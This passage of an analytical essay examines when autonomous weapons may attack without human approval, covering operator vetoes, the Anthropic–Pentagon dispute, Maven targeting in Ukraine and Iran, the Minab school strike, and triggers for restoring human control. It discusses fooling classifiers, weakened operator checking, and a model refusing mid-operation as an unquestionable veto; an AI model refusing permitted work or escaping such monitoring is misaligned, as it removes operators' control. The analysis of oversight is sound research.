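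The threshold depends heavily on how often operators veto correct attacks. If the operator of the mature system stopped only one correct attack in 1,000, a wrong engagement would need to be just 3.3 times as harmful as a missed one to meet the threshold. A commander could therefore tell operators to stop an attack only when they have positive evidence that it is wrong. Operators would probably catch fewer errors under this rule, so the base would have to measure how much it reduces both mistaken vetoes and caught errors.

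Whether the veto is justified also depends on what the system might hit. Shooting down a small friendly drone may do less harm than letting a hostile one through, in which case the veto fails the test even for the early system. But shooting down a helicopter with ten people on board could easily be more than 67 times as bad as missing one small drone. The base could therefore let the system attack small objects without review and still require approval for anything large enough to carry a person. It could enforce this rule mostly with radar, relying little on the classifier.

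An average error rate can hide the days when a veto matters most. Suppose that on one day in 100, a new type of friendly drone raises the system's error rate from 0.1% to 20%. If the operator catches 60% of the errors that day and stops 10% of the correct attacks, the veto does more good than harm as long as a wrong engagement is more than two-thirds as harmful as a missed one. But the commander would need to know in advance which day it was, or keep the veto all year.

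The calculation also treats each attack separately, although catching one error can reveal a fault that is about to cause more. Suppose the mature system's errors come in runs of ten and the operator has a 30% chance of stopping each one. After the first catch, the operator switches the system to approval mode and refuses the rest. On average, about 2.3 of the ten wrong attacks go ahead, instead of seven. This lowers the threshold from about 67 to about 26. If the crew also reversed half of its mistaken vetoes in time, the threshold would fall to about 13.

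Two other omissions make the veto look better than it is. Waiting for a possible veto lets drones get closer, and crews may catch fewer real errors than planted ones.

The test mostly evaluates the practice of reviewing every attack. A stop control that operators use only when something is plainly wrong, such as a gun firing at a helicopter the crew can see through the window, will cause far fewer mistaken stops, so it can pass the test at a base where routine review fails.

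### A machine with authority over pilots

The US Air Force already lets a machine take control from a pilot in one narrow situation. In 2014 it began fitting F-16 fighters with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. If a crash is about to become unavoidable and the pilot has not reacted, the system rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up hard and returns control to the pilot. The pilot can override it. The Air Force credits the system with saving more than ten pilots, including a student who lost consciousness during a hard turn over Arizona in 2016.

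That student would have died if the system had needed the pilot's approval to act. Earlier systems only warned pilots of a coming crash, which doesn't help an unconscious pilot. The engineers made the system wait until the last moment because pilots fly low and dive steeply on purpose. They ranked avoiding harm and staying out of the pilot's way above preventing a crash. If the system had kept interrupting normal flying, pilots would probably have switched it off.

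The system passes the expected-value test easily. A mistaken pull-up usually wastes a few seconds, while a missed one destroys an aircraft and often kills someone. It is a poor precedent for autonomous attack, though, because targets, unlike the ground, can move, hide or be disguised, and a mistaken attack cannot be undone. The closest equivalent on the base is the block on firing towards the village, which also gives the machine authority only to prevent something.

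### Objections that better reliability would weaken

In August 2009, Ray Ramos led a US Army Ranger platoon in the mountains of Khowst, Afghanistan. Twenty hours into a firefight, radio intercepts indicated that enemy fighters were tracking the patrol and closing in. Snipers reported enemy movement, a machine-gun team confirmed it, and Ramos authorised them to fire. They hit the wrong position and wounded two Rangers, one of whom nearly lost his sight. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) argues from this experience that removing humans from lethal decisions would be a mistake.

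The incident could just as easily support the opposite conclusion, since an experienced leader with excellent troops and air support made the wrong decision. Ramos accepts that AI might have helped by combining the sensor feeds and flagging contradictions. But in Ramos's account, every input supported the same conclusion, so there may have been no contradiction to flag. A machine with the same reports would probably have fired too, and sooner, unless it also had the other Rangers' locations.

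Ramos's main argument is that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, on the open ocean or in structured airspace, where there is little to confuse them, but that close combat on the ground is much more ambiguous. A child crouching by a road could be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb. Ramos thinks more data will not solve this, because AI calculates probabilities and does not exercise judgment.

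That goes too far. Soldiers also infer intentions from uncertain cues, and tests could show whether a machine does it better. But the tests would need many realistic scenes in which the testers knew what each person intended, and such scenes are hard to stage or to find in records of real combat. Ramos's distinction between surroundings therefore holds up well in practice, even if the philosophical claim behind it is doubtful. The base falls somewhere in between, because its targets fly but share the sky with helicopters and friendly drones.

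Better test results would weaken the objection about unfamiliar conditions only if the tests covered more of those conditions, rather than extending the record in the same ones. Removing the operator also removes someone who might notice that conditions have changed, although a person who catches only 30% of errors can't be relied on to notice.

Enemy deception is a harder problem because an enemy chooses the conditions. A classifier that mistakes one hostile drone in 10,000 for a bird has an excellent record against ordinary drones, but if the enemy works out what was unusual about that one drone, it can build 1,000 more like it. Cummings points out that researchers have already exploited such weaknesses in software that reads street signs and recognises faces. Testers can hire people to try to fool the system, and a weapon they fail to fool deserves more trust, at least until someone finds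 a new way to deceive it. Decoys fool people too, but the decoys that work on people are often different from those that work on classifiers, so an enemy may find it harder to fool an operator and a classifier together.

One error can also repeat across many weapons. Suppose 100 bases each encounter the same new model of friendly helicopter. If every base relies on its crew, and each crew independently has a 1% chance of attacking it, the expected number of wrong engagements is one. If every base instead relies on the same software, which has a 1% chance of containing a flaw that makes it attack, the expected number is still one, but there is a 99% chance of none and a 1% chance of 100. More reliable software lowers the chance of such a flaw, but not the number of wrong engagements if the flaw exists. That number depends on how many bases run the same software and how quickly someone can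 stop them all.

### Objections that it would leave standing

Weapons that work perfectly could still start a battle that neither side wants. For example, two countries' robot boats might meet during a crisis. One fires a warning shot, as its instructions allow. The other's software classifies the shot as an attack and returns fire, also as instructed, and nearby boats join in. Neither system has misidentified anything, so both still have perfect records, but the two governments have lost the minutes in which they might have called each other. Human crews can also overreact, as the crew of the Vincennes did. The risk of escalation is small for a gun that shoots down drones over its own base, but it would be much larger if the system could also strike the place they came from.

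Judging whether an attack is legal also takes more than identifying the target. The law of war forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. No sensor can measure that advantage, because it depends on the commander's plan. Destroying a bridge may bring a large advantage on the day an enemy column is about to cross it and little the day after. Even software that recognises the bridge every time cannot account for this change unless someone supplies the information.

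People can make some of these judgments in advance, as the Pentagon's directive allows, but they go out of date as the weapon travels further and operates for longer. On the base, a commander can decide at the start of a shift whether the gun may ever fire towards the village, and that answer is unlikely to change before morning. But a weapon that searches a town for two days needs somebody to keep making these judgments.

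Some people object to autonomous killing however well it works, because they believe only a person can understand what it means to take a life and answer for having done so. A related worry, the "responsibility gap", is that nobody may be responsible for a death if nobody could have foreseen what the machine would do. *Lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS)* (2025), a philosophy paper, suggests that collective responsibility could help here, but it still argues for prohibiting weapons with a human out of the loop. It accepts some weapons with a human on the loop under restrictive conditions.

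Cummings, by contrast, argues for an obligation to use better weapons, which supports removing humans from the decision if a machine would kill fewer civilians. Insisting on a human decision would then mean that more civilians die for a principle they may not share. The disagreement is over whether the wrong lies only in who dies or also in how someone decided to kill them, and failure rates cannot settle that question.

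The two sides also disagree about what counts as a person's decision. Horowitz would probably say that a commander who orders the destruction of any enemy vehicle in a valley over the next hour has made one. A critic could reply that nobody decided to kill the people in any particular vehicle. The objection is much weaker when the target is an unmanned drone, since the only people at risk are those the system might hit by mistake.

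The base has good reason to end individual reviews during a mass attack at night if no friendly flights are due and the gun cannot fire towards the village. It has almost no reason to disconnect the stop control, because the crew is close to the gun and a cable is cheap. Fully removing people makes more sense for weapons that no link can reach, such as Horowitz's missile, but those need much stronger evidence and tighter limits before launch.

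### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026, a dispute over who decides when a machine is reliable enough went to court. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In the autumn of 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". The company agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two.

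In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that autonomous weapons may prove critical for national defence, but that today's leading AI systems are "simply not reliable enough" to power them. He said the weapons would also need guardrails that do not yet exist. According to Amodei, Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on improving reliability, but the Pentagon had not accepted.

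The Pentagon objected to a supplier setting the limits. Michael said Anthropic had offered exceptions for the hypersonic missile and drone swarms, but that nobody could list everything the military might need over the next 20 years. In a statement to a court, he said Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. Anthropic disputed parts of his account. Hegseth accused the company of trying to seize "veto power" over military operations.

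It was less clear whether the Pentagon wanted to use Claude in such weapons. Its chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in deploying autonomous weapons (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). About a week later, Michael said the military needed a steady partner for autonomy because "someday it'll be real". As of April, the Pentagon was not publicly known to be using any leading AI model inside an autonomous weapon, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026).

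On 27 February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth moved to designate the company a risk to the military's supply chain. A federal judge in San Francisco ruled mostly for Anthropic in August, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against it for its views. In September, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate designation under a different law, as Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports.

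The appeals court's majority took seriously the danger that an "overly constrained" model might shut down during an operation. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) found it undisputed that Anthropic could not access, change or switch off a model once the Pentagon had deployed it. But a model may still refuse a request because of how the company trained it. A commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, though the military's version had fewer restrictions. A refusal in the middle of an attack would act as a veto that the crew could not question, so testers would need to look for refusals as well as errors.

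On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

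The courts are deciding whether the government may punish Anthropic, not whether its model could safely run a weapon. On the question of safety, both sides argued too generally. Michael's examples, a missile in space and drones over a base, are among the easiest cases for autonomy and are little help in deciding whether a general-purpose AI model should choose targets in a town. Anthropic's judgment covered every fully autonomous weapon, although a model can be reliable enough for one task and far too unreliable for another. Neither Amodei's statement nor Michael's podcast account gives a failure rate for any task.

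A supplier knows things about its model's failures that the military may not, which is a good reason to make it disclose them. That knowledge is a weaker reason to let the supplier decide which missions are acceptable, because the supplier does not command the forces or answer for what they do. A company can still reasonably decline to sell a product for a use it considers unsafe, and the San Francisco court noted that the Pentagon is free to choose another supplier.

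The argument may also have distracted from a more immediate danger. Amodei's statement says that the military uses Claude widely for intelligence analysis and operational planning. ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, an interview with Horowitz, suggests that the real risk is less killer drones than generals who trust their dashboards too much. Because a human is in the loop when AI is used for analysis and planning, neither the company's restriction nor a ban on fully autonomous weapons would address that risk.

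### Nuclear launch

Several states treat nuclear weapons as an exception to any argument for removing humans from decisions. The US, Britain and France pledged in 2022 to maintain human control over decisions to use them, and President Biden and President Xi Jinping of China agreed in November 2024 that humans should control that decision. Two years later, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described a broader understanding between Trump and Xi that covers military AI decisions in general (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). However, "involve" is a weak word, since a commander who switches on an autonomous weapon is involved in what it does.

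The record of false alarms is a strong reason not to automate decisions about nuclear warnings, even though a missile launched from another continent arrives in about half an hour and leaders may have only minutes to respond. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported that the US had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged that a real attack would involve many more and reported a false alarm. The satellites had detected sunlight reflecting off clouds.

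Every known warning of a nuclear missile attack on the US or the Soviet Union has been false, so a machine that launched missiles in response would have been wrong every time. Its daily error rate would still look very low if it ran correctly for years between false alarms. Patriot's record in 2003 had the same weakness on a far smaller scale.

The expected-value test also favors keeping a human veto, even if the veto would catch only a small share of errors. A mistaken launch could kill millions of people and start a war that kills many more. Waiting would do much less harm than that if the country has missile submarines at sea, because the submarines can probably survive a first strike and retaliate later. Better software would do little to change this conclusion, because there are no real attacks on which to test it.

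These commitments cover the decision to launch. A state could still use AI to interpret the satellite data or recommend a response, and a president with six minutes to decide could accept a wrong warning as readily as an operator accepts a wrong label. Petrov had a reason to doubt the warning that was independent of the system that produced it. Leaders will also need independent grounds for doubt, which requires keeping some sources of warning that do not pass through the same software.

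## Reviewing a fielded system and taking authority back

A commander who lets a system attack without approval is relying on evidence about one software version in one set of conditions, and both can change without anyone restricting the system. The Pentagon's directive requires new tests after a change. But a base with an exempt weapon must decide for itself when to return to closer human control, who should order it, and how to keep defending itself in the meantime.

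### How a good record goes out of date

Software updates are probably the most frequent reason to review a fielded system. Hvylya's *130 Sites, 1 Billion Detections* reports that engineers could update the code of Maven, the US military's main AI targeting system, in a single day. A day is too short to repeat thousands of live trials.

An update that improves a system's performance in one environment can worsen it in another. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, give the example of a weapon that developers train on many climates but validate only in temperate parts of Europe. As they tune it to perform well there, it can get worse in the tropics, and the European trials will not reveal this.

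Even a restart can change an important setting. In *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026), the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson recounts a case from Afghanistan in 2001. A device that US troops were using to call in a strike ran out of battery. When it came back on, it had replaced the enemy's coordinates with its own, and the missile hit the Americans. On the air base, a restart after an update might similarly erase the areas the commander had marked for friendly flights.

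Enemies also learn which attacks get through. If drones that fly low along a river reach the base, more will come that way, and a failure rate measured before the change will mostly reflect routes the enemy no longer uses.

A system's record can become irrelevant when the system is put to a new use. Maven's image recognition had searched satellite images for things such as tanks, and its developers tried to adapt it to run on drones and recognise Chinese warships. Manson told Hendrix that spray on a drone boat's lens could make the software lose track of a ship. Satellites don't have that problem, so satellite data would not have revealed it.

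### Maven in Ukraine

Maven began in 2017 as software that picked out objects in drone video. It grew into the Maven Smart System, built by the data company Palantir. The system puts many kinds of intelligence on one digital map and helps staff match targets to weapons, but people still approve each strike.

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, US staff in Europe used Maven to find Russian forces and passed the locations to Ukraine. ARI reports that the image-recognition software had been trained mainly on imagery from Afghanistan and was a poor fit for Ukraine. ARI's source is a CSIS podcast, *Inside Project Maven and AI-Powered Warfare with Katrina Manson*. Manson gives a fuller account in her book *Project Maven* (2026), for which she spoke every Friday for a year with Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran the programme.

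Manson says in *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) that the software had not been adapted to Ukraine, snow or tanks. ARI describes the task as monitoring refugees, while Manson describes a search for Russian armour. Both may be right, since the staff had several jobs. Wrecks were also a difficulty. An official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which runs Maven's image recognition, said the agency had not usually trained its models on destroyed equipment (Albon, 2023, *Geospatial intelligence agency making strides on Project Maven AI*). Models trained without such images may not distinguish an intact tank from one with its turret blown off, which is no longer worth a missile.

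The staff gathered more satellite images and pressed technology companies to retrain the software overnight, using pictures of the long column of Russian tanks heading for Kyiv. The software then began to detect objects. The repair was fast and sensible, but it left almost no time to test the new version. Manson says Ukrainian forces sometimes acted on a location within seconds, so they may not have had time to check it either.

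It is hard to tell how well the repair worked, because no public source seems to give error rates from before and after. Two years later, *Project Maven AI having mixed results on Ukraine's battlefields* (York, 2024) still relayed reports of uneven performance. Figures are available for a different move, from Afghanistan to the Philippines. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Manson's book, reports that models that succeeded 70% of the time in Afghanistan succeeded only 30% of the time in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. A commander in the Philippines who relied on the Afghan figure would have expected less than half the actual failure rate.

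### One target every 86 seconds

The US used Maven on a much larger scale in the war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports more than 1,000 targets struck in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior officials who said Maven identified top-priority targets and helped choose the weapons.

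Striking a thousand targets in a day means an average of 86 seconds between strikes, but the review of each target could have taken much longer. If 50 teams had each reviewed a different target at the same time, they could have spent 72 minutes on each and kept up that pace. Much of the work also came earlier. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*, drawing on the Washington Post, reports that officials had developed possible Iranian targets over several years and added hundreds of locations in the weeks before the attack.

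The average could just as easily include targets that got only a few seconds. US Central Command, which ran the campaign, has said that AI cut some processes from days or hours to seconds. Manson told Hendrix that the number of targets may not be due to AI, and that outsiders cannot judge the vetting unless the military discloses how long it spends on each decision and how many sources it checks. GZERO Media's *GZERO World with Ian Bremmer Podcast* (2026) describes operators clicking through recommendations with little ability to question them, but gives no timings.

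Accounts of what the AI did also differ. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Anthropic's model Claude, running inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Manson says language models such as Claude sped up the process but did not find targets. US officials likewise told The New York Times (2026) that Claude does not directly create targets. The Decoder's number is suspiciously close to the number of strikes, so The Decoder may have confused targets the US hit with targets Claude proposed.

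A review of Maven would need to examine more than the final approval. Manson found that people had been involved at six points in the decision process. By 2023 or 2024, software was replacing them at three of these points, and at a fourth they were becoming supervisors. A commander still made the final decision to strike, so a human remained "in the loop," but people were doing less of the work that might have given the commander a reason to refuse.

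### The Minab school strike

On the first day of the war, at least one US missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* (2026) reports 123 deaths and calls the strike the worst case of civilian harm from US operations in decades. Klare reports more than 170 deaths, mostly of students.

The school stood less than 100 yards from an Iranian Revolutionary Guard naval base. An Amnesty International analysis of satellite images, cited by Air Force Times, found that the building was inside the base's perimeter until a wall appeared between 2013 and 2016. The school had its own website, but US records still listed the building as a military facility.

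Press reports give several explanations for why nobody corrected the records:

- An intelligence analyst noticed the change and flagged it in 2019, but the note never reached the people choosing targets because their systems were not connected, according to a Los Angeles Times report relayed by The Decoder.
- Officials ignored repeated warnings to verify old intelligence again, for reasons of "expediency", three sources told CNN. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that the target-development software itself displayed such alerts.
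- Reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared old and new satellite images, according to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*.

All three could be true, but they call for different fixes. Connecting the databases would have helped with a note that nobody saw, but not with warnings that people saw and dismissed.

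The part AI played is still disputed. In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was an unlikely cause and human error a more likely one. By September, Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) was reporting that a Pentagon investigation had found that AI-assisted targeting and outdated intelligence both contributed. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, which could be true in the narrow sense that Maven correctly displayed a wrong record. It is unclear whether Maven proposed the school, moved it up the list or carried over an entry that people had made years earlier. More than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon on 12 March whether AI had identified the school as a target.

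The Pentagon opened an inquiry into the Iran school strike in March and interviewed service members involved in it, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. An official cited in an Associated Press report in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) said the military had evidence almost immediately that the school's site had been hit. Lawmakers demanded the inquiry's findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The Pentagon had still not released them by 26 November, according to O'Connor, so everything known about them comes from leaks.

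Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses at a congressional hearing on 16 September warned that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions. The Minab strike supports their warning, since it went ahead in a process that required human approval. But it only partly supports the worry about speed. A recent satellite image might have saved the school, but an extra minute spent looking at the same old record would not have. Speed would matter if it was why officials skipped the new check, as "expediency" suggests.

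The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* argues that analysts must know when to question a machine's recommendations. The age of the evidence is one of the easier cues to automate. But if CNN's sources are right, alerts already existed and people bypassed them. A trigger for closer control should therefore halt the process until a named person lifts the halt and records a reason.

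### Checking whether operators still exercise judgement

A commander could use data on what operators do to notice that their checking has weakened before an accident happens. Manson reports that some people expect Maven to improve accountability, because the system tags every piece of data and investigators can trace it through the system. This is plausible, but it depends on who is allowed to read the records and whether anyone looks at them before something goes wrong.

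On the base, the log might record each label, the software version, the control mode, whether the operator opened the camera picture, and how long the decision took. If a careful comparison takes 20 seconds and an operator approves attacks after two seconds, the operator isn't making that comparison. A longer pause is much weaker evidence that the operator is making it carefully, since some of the Berlin students opened every relevant reading and still followed a wrong diagnosis.

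Overrides are easy to count but harder to interpret. Suppose the base's operators normally override the software six times a month, mostly by correcting labels as a precaution. (All the numbers for the base are illustrative.) If nothing has changed and the overrides are independent, about one month in 50 will have 12 or more, and about one month in 400 will have none. Either result is worth investigating. But these odds are only a rough guide, because overrides tend to come in clusters. One flock of gulls, for example, can cause several.

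Overrides may rise because the software has got worse, an enemy is trying something new, or a new operator is nervous. They may fall to almost nothing because the software has improved, nobody is checking it, or operators have stopped using it. When the US first tried Maven's software in Somalia, its labels flickered on and off over the video and marked everything in view. Analysts quickly abandoned it, so they would have recorded almost no overrides. The developers sent someone who knew the analysts' work to sit with them, and together they began to adjust how the labels appeared.

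Reviewers can learn things from incident reports that they can't learn from the counts, but only if crews write the reports. The number of reports may rise after a new commander arrives only because people feel safer admitting mistakes. Reviewers should therefore compare the reports with the log. If the log contains eight late vetoes and the crews reported one, the base has a problem with reporting as well as with late vetoes.

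Planted test cases come closest to measuring judgement directly. During a normal shift, the system could show a recorded friendly drone labelled "hostile", while a separate block prevents the gun from firing at it. The test should disappear as soon as a real threat appears. If 12 operators each get two tests a month, the base has 24 results a month. Crews who still stop 70% of errors in time will stop 12 or fewer of the 24 only about 3% of the time, so a result that low is a good reason to act.

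Operators who know about the tests will probably watch more closely than they otherwise would. This inflates the results slightly, but the extra attention is useful for as long as the tests continue.

### Triggers and who pulls them

| Trigger | Immediate change | Who orders it | Before authority returns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A new software version takes control of the gun | Operators must approve every attack | Nobody, because the system starts in approval mode | Testers compare it with the old version, and crews pass a trial on it |
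| An unfamiliar drone, site or task | Operators must approve attacks in the affected cases | The operator or crew leader | Testers run trials in the new conditions |
| 12 or more overrides in a month | Operators must approve attacks on the type of object involved | The crew leader | Engineers and crews find the cause |
| No overrides in a month, or 12 or fewer of 24 planted errors stopped | The commander narrows the limits on where and at what the gun may fire, and adds a second operator | The base commander | Crews stop enough planted errors |
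| A wrong engagement that nobody can explain | Operators must approve every attack at all bases with that version | The crew leader on site, and the service's safety office elsewhere | Investigators find the cause, and engineers fix it or the limits exclude it |
| More than a third of operators replaced since the last crew trial | The commander narrows the limits and adds a second operator | The base commander | The new crews pass the trial |

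Approval mode is the wrong response to some of these. It protects against a distracted operator but does little about one who approves everything after two seconds. When the problem is the operators, the commander needs tighter limits on the gun and better-prepared operators.

An unexplained wrong engagement warrants a strong response even if the failure rate still looks acceptable, because every base with the same version may have the same flaw. Until someone finds the cause, nobody knows which flights are in danger. If investigators trace the engagement to a broken identification signal on one aircraft, most bases can return to normal within hours.

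Staff turnover is easy to overlook because the machine stays the same. After 1991 the Army kept using Patriot's automatic mode while its crews became less experienced. Counting trained people can also be misleading. Hvylya reports 13,000 Maven accounts at Central Command but only 2,500 regular users, who log in at least a few times a week. A base should count only operators who have recently shown that they can stop a planted error.

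People close to the console should be able to reduce the system's authority at once, without proving that something is wrong. Someone who isn't responsible for the pace of operations, such as an officer from the service's test organisation, should decide when to restore it. The base commander should still be able to lift a restriction during an attack, but the log should record who did it and why, and an outside officer should review the decision the next day.

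### What stepping back costs

The most obvious loss is speed, since one operator in approval mode cannot properly check ten drones that arrive together. A commander who puts the whole system into approval mode because of a problem with gulls may let a hostile drone through, so the restriction should be as narrow as the evidence allows. If the software has trouble only at dusk, it can keep its normal authority at noon.

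An enemy who works out what triggers a restriction could also set it off deliberately, by sending harmless objects until the crew overrides the system more often, then attacking while the crew is approving shots one at a time. Keeping restrictions narrow limits this risk too, and so does letting the crew leader approve fire on a whole group of objects coming from a direction with no friendly flights.

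In Iran, more checking might have taken less work than the pace of the strikes suggests. If an analyst needs one hour per target to compare old and new satellite images, 1,000 targets need 1,000 hours, or 13 analysts for two working weeks. (These figures are also illustrative.) Analysts could have done most of that work before the war, at least for fixed sites such as the one in Minab, but not for vehicles that US forces found on the move.

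Speed also has to bring some benefit. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory" and that the war had not borne this out. His argument is fairly strong for a bombing campaign, where a target like a building will usually still be there the next day. It is much weaker for the air base, where a drone that gets through can kill people within seconds.

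A shortage of trained operators may be a harder limit than time. Staffing one extra seat at the console day and night takes 168 hours a week, so the base needs at least five more operators once it allows for leave and illness. Under the earlier syllabus, each operator needs about six weeks of instruction and several months of supervised shifts. The base therefore has to train them before a trigger goes off and keep them qualified while the system is running well, which uses up part of the saving that made veto mode attractive.

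False alarms also waste time and goodwill. Together, the monthly limits for overrides and planted errors would trigger one by chance about every year and a half, which crews can probably tolerate. If the alarms came every week, the commander would soon find a way to bypass them.

### The base after an update

Suppose the base-defence system has a good daytime record and will attack unless an operator vetoes it. The maker sends an update that should stop the software from mistaking birds for drones.

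The base first runs the new version on recordings of 30,000 objects, about 150 days of traffic, and lists the 240 objects that the old and new versions label differently. Operators can check these against the camera pictures and the flight schedule in about 80 minutes, at 20 seconds each. They find that the new version correctly labels 200 birds that the old version had labeled as drones. Another 37 changes make no practical difference. In the last three cases, all at dusk, the new version labels a friendly drone as hostile.

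The update has made the software more accurate overall but more dangerous to friendly drones. Comparing the two versions cannot reveal mistakes that both make, so it does not replace fresh trials.

Meanwhile the old version keeps control of the gun, and the new version runs on a second computer with no connection to any weapon. In 15 days the new version labels another 3,000 live objects. Not all of these are independent trials, but the base loses no protection while it waits. If the update were urgent, say because the old version could not detect a new type of hostile drone, the new version would have to take over immediately in approval mode.

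Crews then take a short course that covers the three dusk errors and complete a trial with the new version. If they pass and the live results are good, the test officer lets the new version attack by day unless someone vetoes the attack. It still needs approval to attack at dusk until engineers fix the fault. The old version stays installed so crews can switch back within minutes.

The next month passes without an override, which triggers a review. The commander checks the results of the planted tests. If operators stopped 18 of the 24 errors, then most likely their earlier overrides were mainly to correct errors involving birds, and the update has made those overrides unnecessary. If they stopped only 11, they have probably stopped checking, and the commander should narrow the gun's limits and retrain the operators.

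In the better case, the base also has to change how many overrides it considers normal. If operators now override the software only once a month on average, more than a third of months will have no overrides. The count can then no longer show whether people have stopped paying attention, so the base has to rely on planted errors instead.
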